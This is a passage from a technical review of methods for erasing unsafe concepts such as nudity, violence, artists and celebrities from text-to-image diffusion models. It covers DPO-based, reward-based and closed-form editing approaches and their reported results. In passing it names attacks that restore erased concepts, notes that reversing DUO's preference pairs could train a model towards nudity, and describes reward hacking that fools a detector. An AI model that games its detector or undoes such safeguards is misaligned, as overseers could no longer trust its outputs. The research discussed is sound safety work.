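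d⁺ = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ⁺)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_ref(xₜ⁺)‖²

This is the change in error relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Define d⁻ in the same way for the unsafe picture. With the remaining constants absorbed into β, the loss is

L = −average of log σ(−β(d⁺ − d⁻))

The loss falls when the error on the safe image goes down or the error on the unsafe image goes up. As with gradient ascent, the error is only a proxy for the likelihood.

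The DUO paper prints this loss with a plus sign before the original model's error on the unsafe picture, but d⁻ requires a minus. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the standard form with the minus, and Park and colleagues also use the minus when they explain the formula. If the loss were implemented as printed, the sigmoid's argument would start at 2β times the original error instead of at zero. With β = 500 and an error of 0.1, it would start at 100, where the gradient is practically zero, and the model would learn nothing. DUO did learn, so its code presumably has the right sign.

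Park and colleagues found that the KL term alone didn't protect the rest of the model well enough. They added a penalty on any change in its output at the last step, T, where the input is pure noise:

L_prior = ‖ε̂_ref(x_T) − ε̂(x_T)‖²

They limited the penalty to pure noise so that it wouldn't preserve the unsafe features that appear at later stages of generation. The printed total loss subtracts this penalty, which would encourage the change the penalty is meant to prevent, so the minus sign is probably another mistake. Without the penalty and with a small β, images generated from everyday captions became unrecognisable.

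### Why the push fades

Write z for the sigmoid's argument, −β(d⁺ − d⁻), which grows as the model comes to favour the safe picture. The gradient of the loss is

β · σ(−z) · (gradient of the safe picture's error − gradient of the unsafe picture's error)

The factor σ(−z) scales the update. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when z = 0, and falls to 0.12 at z = 2 and 0.007 at z = 5. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have almost no further effect.

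Plain gradient ascent has no such factor to shrink its updates as the error grows. In the single-number example from the section on gradient ascent, the prediction was off by 0.1 at the start, by 0.12 after one step and by about 3.8 after 20. Suppose DPO takes the same first step, with β = 500 and the safe picture's error held constant. The squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.0144, so the argument of the factor becomes −500 · 0.0044, or −2.2, and the factor falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. The second step therefore adds only about 0.005 to the error. After 20 steps the prediction is off by about 0.14, and the updates are still shrinking.

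The value of β determines how early the factor starts to slow training. At β = 500, a difference of 0.01 between d⁻ and d⁺ reduces the factor to 0.007, while at β = 100 the same reduction takes a difference of 0.05. Park and colleagues scaled the learning rate inversely with β, so the first updates were about equally strong at every setting. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 0.5 and DUO becomes plain gradient descent on the safe images and gradient ascent on the unsafe ones. Park and colleagues found that image quality then deteriorated and unrelated content changed.

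### DUO's results on nudity and violence

Park and colleagues ran DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights added to the frozen network, and left the cross-attention layers unchanged so that the removal would depend less on the prompt. They tested β values of 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000.

For nudity, DUO reached a defence success rate of nearly 90% against prompts and learned tokens designed to bring the content back. The attacks included Ring-A-Bell, which searches for prompts whose embeddings resemble unsafe ones, and Concept Inversion, which uses the model's weights to learn a new token for the removed content. Park and colleagues recommend β = 500 against attackers who can only submit prompts and β = 250 against those who have the weights. The result against attackers with the weights should be discounted somewhat, because many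 of the images counted as safe were ruined.

Everyday pictures changed little. The FID was 13.65 at β = 500 and 13.59 at β = 250, compared with 13.52 for the original model. The reported CLIP scores are 19.88 at β = 500 and 30.84 at β = 250, compared with 30.95 for the original. The 19.88 looks like a misprint because it is about a third below the original score, even though β = 500 is the milder setting and Park and colleagues describe DUO's scores as comparable to those of other methods.

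Violence was harder to remove than nudity. Defence success rates were lower, and reducing β degraded other images more steeply, with FID rising from 13.37 at β = 1,000 to 18.28 at β = 500. Training was also less stable, so Park and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of their four kinds of violence. They attribute the difference to violence being more abstract. A matched pair is certainly harder to define. Putting clothes on a figure leaves most of a scene intact, whereas a man "in comfort" may differ from a bleeding man in expression, posture and surroundings.

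DUO also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of the older U-Net design. This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on the U-Net. The model's FID went from 21.83 to 21.26 at β = 500 and to 20.49 at β = 250.

### AlignGuard and hundreds of concepts

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen et al., 2024) extended the approach from a few concepts to 723, in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. A language model wrote an unsafe prompt for a concept, then rewrote it to remove the unsafe element while changing as little else as possible. The image generator produced an image for each prompt. The resulting dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs, of which 15,690 were for training.

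This is close to the shortcut that Park and colleagues rejected because it changes unrelated features. It worked for AlignGuard, perhaps because the rewritten prompts still describe most of the scene and thousands of varied pairs average out the accidental differences.

AlignGuard applies the Diffusion-DPO loss twice to each pair. One term makes the safe image the preferred response to the unsafe prompt, and the other makes it the preferred response to the safe prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore prompts in general. Liu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of seven categories, then merged them with a procedure they call Co-Merge. They ran 100 unsafe prompts through every adapter and recorded, for each neuron, which adapter gave the strongest response on the largest number of prompts. The merged adapter uses that adapter's weights for the neuron.

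On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of test pictures that automatic detectors flagged as inappropriate fell from 0.51 to 0.07. On two sets of human-written prompts, it fell from 0.36 to 0.11 and from 0.52 to 0.16. The merged adapter scored between 0.04 and 0.09 in every category, while a single adapter trained on all the data scored between 0.16 and 0.22. The FID worsened from 69.77 to 70.96. These values aren't comparable with DUO's because FID depends on the number of pictures, and Liu and colleagues used only 3,000 captions. On the larger model SDXL, the FID worsened more, from 68.90 to 75.20.

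Liu and colleagues say that AlignGuard's 723 concepts are about seven times more than earlier methods could handle, because those methods degrade beyond roughly 100. The competing models collapsed when given all 723 concepts, so the main comparison gave them only the seven category names. The best competing method, a prompt-based one called ESD-u, reached 0.22. The comparison supports the claim about scale, but it is weaker evidence about which method would do better on a single concept, because AlignGuard had thousands of detailed examples and the other methods had seven labels.

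The most direct evidence for matched pairs comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues changed only the preferred picture:

| Preferred picture for an unsafe prompt | Share flagged as inappropriate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 |
| Unsafe picture with a warning sign on top | 0.16 | 70.01 |
| Matched safe picture | 0.07 | 70.96 |

Training the model to produce a standard refusal image, such as a black image or a warning sign, worked badly here, although language models can refuse with a standard sentence. A black image differs from the unsafe image in every respect, so the pair doesn't show the model which feature to remove. Using a safe image matched to the unsafe one removed much more of the unsafe content, with about the same image quality as using the warning sign.

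The evidence on the amount of data is less clear. The full set gave the best result, and Liu and colleagues conclude that AlignGuard benefits from large datasets. However, the flagged share did not fall steadily as the data increased. It was 0.10 with a tenth of the data, 0.16 with a quarter and 0.17 with half. The full set more clearly improved prompt following, raising the CLIP score to 32.32 from about 27 with any of the smaller sets.

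DPO learns whichever preference the pairs encode, and its loss does not define what is unsafe. Lei and colleagues used this to set different limits for different users. They simulated 1,000 users and built 44,100 pairs, reversing the preference when a user accepts the kind of content shown. An adapter then adjusts the model to the user's profile. Someone with the model's weights could also reverse DUO's pairs and train the model towards generating nudity.

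### Models that draw in a few steps

Developers increasingly distil image generators, which means training a copy that needs two to eight denoising steps instead of 50 to 100. Applying unlearning to the original and distilling it again takes a lot of computation. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite one distillation method that took 36 hours on 72 high-end processors. They wanted to apply unlearning directly to the distilled copy, and they argue that Diffusion-DPO measures the wrong error for this.

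In an ordinary diffusion model, the predicted noise determines the predicted clean picture:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

The squared error in x̂₀ is the squared error in the noise multiplied by (1 − aₜ)/aₜ, so training to reduce one also reduces the other. This relation does not hold for some distilled models, which output a weighted mixture of x̂₀ and the noisy input xₜ.

Their method, CePU, replaces the noise error in the DPO loss with a consistency error. To compute it, CePU adds the same noise to a picture at two neighbouring strengths, has the model predict the clean picture from each, and measures the squared distance between the predictions. Few-step models depend on these predictions agreeing. Training with the new loss increases agreement on safe pictures and reduces it on unsafe ones. A further term keeps predictions for safe prompts close to those of the original model.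 The derivation drops the interactions between different steps, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a heuristic that is not guaranteed to match the true reward.

They tested nudity removal on six sets of prompts that they had not used in training. They define defence success as the percentage fall in NudeNet detections, whereas Park and colleagues report the share of pictures that are safe.

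| Model | Method | Detections | Defence success | Change to harmless pictures (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper-V8-LCM | None | 3,120 | – | – |
| | DUO | 301 | 90.35% | 0.054 |
| | AlignGuard | 217 | 93.04% | 0.101 |
| | CePU | 130 | 95.83% | 0.083 |
| SD-Turbo | None | 876 | – | – |
| | DUO | 98 | 88.81% | 0.084 |
| | AlignGuard | 16 | 98.17% | 0.137 |
| | CePU | 6 | 99.32% | 0.079 |

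Of these methods, CePU removed the most detections on both models. But DUO removed around nine tenths of the detections, so the table doesn't support the claim that the older losses are ineffective on distilled models. DUO also altered harmless images less than CePU did on DreamShaper.

CePU's advantage over DUO was larger for celebrities. When used to remove Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, both methods reduced recognition of her from 61% to zero. Recognition of other celebrities fell from 68% to 26% with DUO, but only to 55% with CePU. On an older version of the model, CePU left Jolie recognisable in 19% of pictures. A CePU run takes about 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card.

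Objects expose a limit of working with pairs. A dressed person is a natural counterpart to a nude one, but a church has no obvious "safe" version. For objects, Patel and colleagues dropped the preferred picture and used

L = −average of log σ(β · d⁻)

with the consistency error in d⁻. This is gradient ascent with DPO's brake. Averaged over ten kinds of object, recognition of the target fell from 64% to zero, and recognition of the other nine fell only from 62% to 61%. The retention term was still active, so the experiment doesn't show how much the brake achieves by itself. It does suggest that a matched safe picture isn't always necessary when the target is a distinct object.

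### When both pictures get worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss can fall even when the error on the safe picture rises. If the error rises by 0.02 on the safe picture and by 0.05 on the unsafe one, d⁺ − d⁻ is −0.03 and the loss falls, although the model has become worse at both.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found this pattern when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on human preferences between pictures. Both errors gradually rose while the gap widened. Long training produced oversaturated colours and odd textures. The fading factor σ(−z) can't correct the imbalance because it shrinks both gradients equally.

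Their remedy limits the push away from the rejected picture. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred picture's error and g_l that of the rejected one, and multiply the second by a factor λ. A small step of size η then changes the preferred picture's error by approximately

−η(‖g_w‖² − λ · (g_w · g_l))

This is zero or negative as long as

λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

If the dot product is zero or negative, any positive λ is safe. If g_w is (1, 0) and g_l is (2, 1), the limit on λ is 0.5. At that limit, the step points along (0, 0.5), at a right angle to g_w, so to a first approximation the preferred picture's error does not change. Gradient surgery achieves a similar result by changing the direction of the forget gradient, whereas Diffusion-SDPO only shortens it.

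Computing these gradients over all the weights raised the time per training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore used the gradients at the network's output, which took 184 seconds per step and gave almost the same scores. They included an extra safety margin to allow for the approximation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, images from the safeguarded version beat those from ordinary Diffusion-DPO in 68% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic measures. The gains on SDXL were smaller.

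Fu and colleagues tested general picture preferences and image editing rather than unlearning. Their objection still applies to DUO, since DUO's penalty at pure noise doesn't stop the error on safe pictures from rising at other noise levels. But their safeguard works by weakening the push away from unsafe pictures, so it would also reduce forgetting, and how much is an open question.

### Writing the target distribution down

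DPO reaches its tilted distribution indirectly, through a reward that the pairs only imply. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, start from the distribution itself. Among all models whose pictures show the unwanted concept no more than a set amount on average, they look for the one closest to the original in KL divergence. For a prompt y, the answer is

p*(x | y) = p_pre(x | y) · exp(−β · E(x)) / Z(y)

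where p_pre is the original model and E(x), the "forget energy", measures how strongly a picture shows the concept. This has the same form as DPO's optimum, with −βE(x) in place of r(x)/β. The symbol β works in opposite directions, however: a larger β means more forgetting in TILDE and less change in DUO.

The formula also leaves the relative likelihood of two pictures unchanged if both have zero energy. George and colleagues compute the energy from the CLIP similarity between a picture and a short description of the concept. The energy is zero when the similarity is below 0.22 and rises exponentially above that threshold. When they removed the threshold for Pikachu, unlearning removed Pikachu completely, but accuracy on related concepts was only 8%, because every picture resembles Pikachu a little.

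TILDE trains the model with a GFlowNet, a method for producing outputs in proportion to a given score rather than only the highest-scoring ones. The network learns only the correction to the original model's denoising steps. Training needs a detector that recognises the concept, but no pairs or replacement concept. The detector here relies on the concept's name, so TILDE falls between the instance-level and concept-level groups.

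George and colleagues compared TILDE with DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a vision-language model to check whether the target had disappeared and whether related concepts remained.

| Target | Forgotten, DUO | Forgotten, TILDE | Related concepts kept, DUO | Related concepts kept, TILDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Characters and celebrities | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
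| Styles | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

On unrelated prompts the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.84 to 0.88. DUO's weakness is with neighbouring concepts, which everyday captions would hardly reveal. Park and colleagues had warned that unlearning may degrade content that looks very similar to the target, and they suggested adding pairs that cover such content. TILDE did better on characters and styles but slightly worse on objects, so an explicit target distribution doesn't guarantee that training preserves neighbouring concepts.

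### Rewards without pairs

A developer with a reliable detector can also use its output directly as a reward. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues, 2026) treats each denoising step as a decision and scores the finished picture, for instance by one minus the probability that it is pornographic. Because a single final score gives little information about which steps were responsible, the method trains a second network, the critic, to predict that score from a half-finished picture. If the actual score is higher than the prediction, training makes the denoising step taken from that half-finished picture more likely, and otherwise less likely.

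On a benchmark of 20 kinds of object, the method removed the target in 95.37% of pictures and kept 81.64% accuracy on the other objects. For nudity, NudeNet detected 40 exposed body parts in images that the unlearned Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from a standard set of prompts, compared with 743 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. On a separate test, the attack success rate was zero with ordinary unsafe prompts and 9.67% after an automated search had altered them.

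The main risk is reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce pictures that still show the content but that the detector misses. Vysotskyi and colleagues reduced the chance of overlooking this by using a different detector to test for nudity than the one used in training. Their method also has no explicit retention term, and maximising a reward alone can harm performance on unrelated prompts. When George and colleagues replaced TILDE's training with plain reward maximisation, the model still forgot Pikachu in 98% of cases, but its accuracy on unrelated prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.33.

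## Redirecting the concept's prompt to something harmless

People usually describe the picture they want from an image generator in words. Changing what the word "nudity" produces therefore affects every picture the word could have produced, not only those in a forget set. The developer doesn't have to collect unsafe pictures, which are unpleasant to work with and sometimes illegal to possess. Most of the network can stay unchanged, because the prompt enters it through a small part of the weights.

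*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for working with words. Unlearning from examples requires someone to identify them, but a model may have learned what nudity looks like from a large and unknown part of its training data. The concept still has a name, which can be used instead. Erasure then depends on how well the name picks out the concept, and much of the research since 2023 tries to make up for names that cover too little or too much.

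### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues proposed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which reverses classifier-free guidance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes ESD as the first method for erasing concepts from text-to-image diffusion models.

Let p(x) be the probability of a picture without any prompt, and p(c | x) the probability that picture x shows the concept c. ESD aims for a model whose pictures, when someone asks for c, have a probability proportional to

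p(x) / p(c | x)^η

A picture therefore becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the effect. Bayes' rule replaces p(c | x) with p(x | c) / p(x), apart from a constant. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy picture, with the sign reversed. Taking logarithms and gradients therefore turns the formula into a target for the noise prediction:

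ε̂(zₜ, c) ← ε̂_ref(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε̂_ref(zₜ, c) − ε̂_ref(zₜ, ∅)]

Here ε̂_ref is again the frozen original model, and the bracket is the guidance direction, which ESD subtracts.

Suppose that at one location the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the new target for "Van Gogh" is 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. Guidance then magnifies the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. With guidance strength w = 6.5, the combined prediction changes from 2.45 in the original model to −2.05 in the edited model, so guidance now pushes pictures away from Van Gogh instead of towards him.

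Training needs no outside images. At each of 1,000 steps, the edited model partly denoises an image from the concept's prompt. The frozen model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the formula combines the two predictions into the target.

Gandikota and colleagues tested two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains only the rest of the U-Net, although later papers sometimes describe ESD-u as training the whole network. Cross-attention adds the features of a car only when the prompt contains "car", while other layers contribute them whether or not the word appears. ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt named him and barely changed other painters' styles. ESD-u removed parts of his style from images in many painters' styles. This wider effect is useful for removing nudity, because prompts that don't mention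 nudity often produce nude images.

On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, ESD-u cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Its FID on everyday captions was 13.68, compared with 14.50 for the original model. In a test of style removal, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. The original model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly more than real works by similar artists. After ESD-x, imitations averaged 1.12.

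The method worked less well on objects. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier's recognition of the target fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. When the target was churches, the edited model stopped drawing crosses but still drew the building, and the classifier still found a church in 54.2% of church pictures, down from 73.8% before editing.

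### Concept Ablation and the anchor

ESD trains the model to move away from a concept but doesn't specify what the model should generate instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated. Methods that use an anchor choose in advance a harmless concept to replace the erased one.

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced this approach at about the same time as ESD. To replace Grumpy Cat, a cat famous on the internet, with an ordinary cat, they took the following steps:

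1. Have ChatGPT write 200 prompts that contain the word "cat".
2. Generate 1,000 pictures from these prompts.
3. Replace "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt.
4. Add noise to the pictures, and train the model to predict the same noise for the new prompt as for the old one.

With c_t for the target prompt and c_a for the anchor prompt, the loss is

L = average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, c_a) − ε̂(xₜ, c_t)‖

Training holds the first prediction fixed and adjusts only the second. This brings the distribution of pictures for "Grumpy Cat" closer to that for "cat", as measured by KL divergence. Kumari and colleagues also continued ordinary training on the cat pictures, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise make the model worse at generating ordinary cats.

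They compared this with a form of gradient ascent that stops once the error reaches a cap. Ascent gradually produced noise and damaged related concepts, such as the robot BB8 when the target was R2D2. Redirection avoided both problems because it always trained the model towards a real picture.

Redirection is a concept-level method, but it can also remove a single memorised image. Kumari and colleagues took eight prompts that made Stable Diffusion copy a training picture and redirected them to anchor prompts, which were paraphrases that rarely triggered the copy. The share of generated images that were copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3% on average, and from 26.5% to zero for the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz.

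The same experiments showed that a concept removed by name can still be produced by other prompts. After the removal of "Van Gogh", the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his *The Starry Night*. Kumari and colleagues could remove that painting too, but only by adding it as another target. When they trained only the embedding of the target's name, a small misspelling could bring the target back. Training the cross-attention layers prevented this.

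### Unified Concept Editing

ESD and Concept Ablation train the network step by step. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which calculates the new weights directly. UCE changes only the matrices that turn text embeddings into the keys and values of cross-attention.

Write W₀ for one of these matrices and c for the embedding of a word, so that W₀c is the word's key or value. UCE looks for a new matrix W that gives each erased word the output of its anchor and leaves a list of preserved words unchanged:

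minimise Σ_E ‖W·cᵢ − W₀·aᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖W·cⱼ − W₀·cⱼ‖²

E is the list of erased words cᵢ with anchors aᵢ, and P is the list of preserved words cⱼ. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

W = (Σ_E W₀aᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The second bracket has an inverse only if the embeddings on the two lists span the whole embedding space. To guarantee this, UCE adds one artificial preserved vector for each coordinate.

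UCE's calculation takes less than a minute. In the test on ten objects, recognition of the target fell to 2.6%, against 12.6% with ESD-u, and recognition of the other nine stayed at 79.8%, slightly above the original model's rate. Recognition of churches fell to 8.4%. UCE cut nudity detections on I2P by 49%, while ESD-u cut them by 64% in the same comparison, but it changed harmless pictures about half as much as ESD-u did.

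One calculation can also erase many concepts. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists at once with an FID of 15.09, against 14.49 for the original model. With 500 artists, the FID rose to 72.40 and the CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 21.06. They suggest that a model needs a minimum number of artists to produce good images. MACE, a 2024 method, combines closed-form edits of the cross-attention layers with a small trained adapter for each concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* reports that MACE can erase up to 100 concepts.

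*PIU* (2026), a paper on removing individual faces, still treats UCE as a standard reference method. Few recent papers recommend UCE or ESD in their original form, but many newer methods use ESD's target or UCE's equation as a component.

### UCE in two dimensions

A small example shows what the least-squares solution does to words on neither list. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates and W₀ is the identity matrix, so each word's output equals its embedding. The word to erase has the embedding (1, 0), and its anchor's output is zero. The word to preserve has the embedding (0, 1).

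The erased word adds nothing to the first bracket, because its target is zero. The preserved word adds the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The second bracket is the identity. The solution is therefore

W = the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1)

This matrix sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, as intended. A related word at (0.6, 0.8), which shares part of its meaning with the erased word, becomes (0, 0.8). Its length falls only from 1 to 0.8, so most of its signal remains.

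The edit works if the second coordinate encodes something harmless, such as the presence of a person. If it encodes part of what makes a picture nude, that part still reaches the image, so editing one keyword may not remove the whole concept. The edit also causes collateral damage, because a harmless word at (0.6, 0.8) would lose its first coordinate too.

Suppose the developer notices the damage and adds (0.6, 0.8) to the preserved list. The matrix can satisfy only two of the three constraints exactly, so least squares spreads the error over all three words. The solution is now the matrix with rows (0.18, 0.24) and (0, 1). It maps the erased word to (0.18, 0) instead of zero, and the newly preserved word to (0.3, 0.8), halfway between its original output and its output after the first edit. The output for (0, 1), which the first edit had preserved, shifts to (0.24, 1).

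### Covering more than one keyword

One response is to search for the embeddings that an edit has missed. RECE, a 2024 method, starts with a UCE edit and then calculates which embedding would make the edited matrix reproduce the erased concept's original output as closely as possible. It erases that embedding too and repeats the process. In the last example, the erased word still gives (0.18, 0), so an embedding of about (5.6, 0) would restore the full output of (1, 0). RECE limits the length of the embeddings it searches for, because a real prompt is very unlikely to produce an extremely long one. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) groups RECE with UCE as a fast closed-form method.

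*Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a concept spreads around its keyword by adding random noise to the embedding of "a photo of Church" in unedited Stable Diffusion. A classifier still ranked "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures at a noise ratio of 0.3, and for 54% at 0.5. The concept therefore occupies a region of the embedding space rather than a single point.

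In a linear edit such as UCE, an embedding very close to (1, 0) also comes out close to zero, so the experiment doesn't prove that an edit at the centre of the region misses the rest. The wordings it misses are further away, and random noise imitates them only roughly.

Diversified Unlearning places the target in everyday contexts and uses the same context in the target and anchor prompts. Training redirects "Henry Cavill waving" to a prompt in which the anchor is waving, rather than redirecting "Henry Cavill" alone to the anchor. GPT-4o or GPT-5 writes the contexts. Since both prompts include waving, they differ mainly in the actor's identity, much as DUO's paired pictures differ mainly in nudity.

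In a comparison on five objects, the pairing of target and anchor prompts mattered more than the variety of prompts. In one version, Pham and colleagues varied the target prompts but redirected all of them to the anchor concept alone.

| Training prompts | Target removed | Other objects preserved |
|---|---|---|
| ESD with one keyword | 89.1% | 47.0% |
| ESD with varied prompts, bare anchor | 98.7% | 35.0% |
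| ESD with the same context on both sides | 95.4% | 73.0% |

Pairing varied prompts with a bare anchor removed the concept most fully, but the model also unlearned the contexts in those prompts. Using the same context in each prompt and its anchor made removal slightly weaker but preserved about twice as many of the other objects.

Whole prompts worked badly for methods like UCE, which edit the text's keys and values directly, because the text encoder mixes the target with its context and the edit erased both. Pham and colleagues therefore blended a very small amount of related embeddings, such as "an actor", into the target's own tokens and added the related words to the preserved list. The gains were less reliable. When they removed ten celebrities, resemblance to the targets fell from 4.48 to 2.83 on a scale of 100, but the score for preserved subjects also fell, from 31.42 to 24.40. Mario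 remained more recognisable after removal with the diversified version of UCE than with the plain version.

Across five methods and five kinds of target, the diversified versions won 37 of 50 comparisons, tied 6 and lost 7. The choice of method still mattered more than diversification. On I2P, diversification cut ESD's nudity detections from 377 to 212, but the newer method ACE had only 39 before diversification and 26 after it. ESD's 377 is much higher than the 134 in its original paper, probably because Pham and colleagues trained the cross-attention layers, which the original paper described as the wrong choice for nudity.

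### Adding pictures to the words

Even many words may describe a concept poorly. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) introduced Co-Erasing, which adds example pictures to ESD's text prompt. Pictures bring back the problem of the nude woman in the forest, because a picture of a gun also shows a dark metal object in somebody's hand. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used Co-Erasing to remove guns, and the model's success rate at drawing cameras fell from 92.5% to 39.7%.

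The paper's own method, TICoE, uses a wider range of text descriptions and uses pictures more selectively. For a church, GPT-5 writes descriptions such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At each training step, TICoE takes a random weighted average of their embeddings, with positive weights that sum to one. This average stays between known descriptions of a church, whereas an arbitrary combination could be meaningless. The image generator also produces reference pictures of the concept. TICoE adds noise to one of them, resizes its latent to three scales, and uses a small trained network to combine the results, so that training covers both detail and overall layout. The loss is the same as ESD's.

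After TICoE removed guns, the model drew cameras with 92.1% success, almost as well as before, compared with 68.3% for ESD and 87.3% for UCE. After tench was removed, the model could still draw goldfish in 96.3% of cases with TICoE and 59.6% with UCE. Li and colleagues attribute TICoE's results to the multi-scale pictures, but the loss contains no term that protects cameras or goldfish, so the explanation remains uncertain. The method also loses part of the original appeal of using words, because somebody has to generate pictures of the unwanted content.

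### Matching distributions

Concept Ablation compares predictions prompt by prompt, so its effect may be limited to the prompts used in training. In *Unlearning Concepts in Diffusion Model via Concept Domain Correction*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the outputs for the target and the anchor indistinguishable as groups.

Their method, DoCo, uses adversarial training, in which two networks compete. The image generator removes a little noise from a picture, once with the target's prompt and once with the anchor's. A second network, the discriminator D, sees a result and estimates the probability that it came from the anchor. Training solves

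min over the generator, max over D: average of log D(x_a) + average of log(1 − D(x_t))

where x_a and x_t are the slightly denoised results for the anchor and the target. The discriminator becomes better at telling them apart, and the generator changes until it can't. The discriminator trains alone for the first 1,000 of 2,000 steps, so that the generator has a competent opponent from the start.

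DoCo also applies gradient surgery, but only when the forgetting and retaining gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

When Wu and colleagues used DoCo to remove Snoopy, the share of pictures that CLIP classified as Snoopy rather than as the anchor fell from 93.0% to 35.8%. Concept Ablation reduced it only to 74.9%. For Mickey Mouse, which they wanted to keep, the share fell from 93.3% to 89.2% with DoCo and to 31.7% with ESD.

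Wu and colleagues also show that removing "Van Gogh" stopped "Starry Night" from producing the painting, and that removing "Dog" stopped "Husky" from producing a husky, although neither "Starry Night" nor "Husky" was in the training set. They give example pictures but no success rate. Kumari and colleagues had already removed the painting in some cases without matching distributions, by training on pictures of the target concept instead of the anchor. The choice of training pictures may therefore explain part of the apparent generalisation.

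### Choosing the anchor

The anchor determines what a user sees in place of the erased concept and affects how much else changes. For nudity, UCE uses the empty prompt. So does Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, a 2023 method that drops ESD's subtraction because its developers suspected that the guidance term made training unstable, according to *All but One*. ESD with η = 0 would have the same target. With this anchor, a user who asks for a nude may receive a picture of anything. The empty prompt isn't truly neutral, because the text encoder gives it a meaningful embedding from which the model generates coherent pictures, as Pham and colleagues point out.

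A broader category keeps more of the request, so someone who asks for olive trees by Van Gogh gets an ordinary painting of olive trees. Kumari and colleagues found that "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the scientific name of the cat family, both worked as anchors for Grumpy Cat. They concluded that the exact choice matters little, but both anchors are close to the target. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a later study of Concept Ablation, found that the method works less well when the anchor is far from the target. A close anchor is also risky, since *All but One* reports that the method's effect leaks to neighbouring concepts.

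*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes AGE, which searches for a suitable anchor for each concept. Independent tests give mixed results on how well this protects the rest of the model. When single objects were removed, AGE did much less damage than ESD. But when Pham and colleagues removed ten celebrities at once, AGE scored 6.98 out of 100 for preserved subjects, compared with 31.68 for ESD. Anchors that work well for individual concepts may work poorly when ten concepts are removed together.

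### A closed form that protects other words exactly

In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues address the compromise built into UCE. They prove that if a preserved word overlaps enough with the erased one, any UCE edit that changes the erased word must also change the preserved word by at least a fixed fraction as much. Their method instead makes preservation a strict condition by writing the new matrix as W₀ + D and requiring D·c = 0 for every preserved word c.

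The calculation has two steps, each a geometric projection:

1. Choose several safe concepts, and take as the anchor the part of the target's embedding that lies in the space they span. This keeps the required change small.
2. Among all changes D that have no effect on the preserved words, find the one that brings the target's output closest to the anchor's.

In the two-dimensional example, take (0.6, 0.8) as the only preserved word and zero as the target's new output. The change can act only on an input's component along (0.8, −0.6), which is at a right angle to the preserved word. The solution is the matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1). It sends (1, 0) to zero and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, but it moves (0, 1), which was not on the preserved list, to (0.75, 1). Using the projection in step 1 as the anchor instead of zero reduces this shift from 0.75 to 0.6.

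Protecting some words exactly can therefore disturb others more. If the developer listed both (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), no change would be possible. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, which leaves far more room for change, but a long list of preserved words can still use it up. For long lists, Zhang and colleagues protect only the main directions and accept a small, bounded error in the rest.

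They tested the method on ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4:

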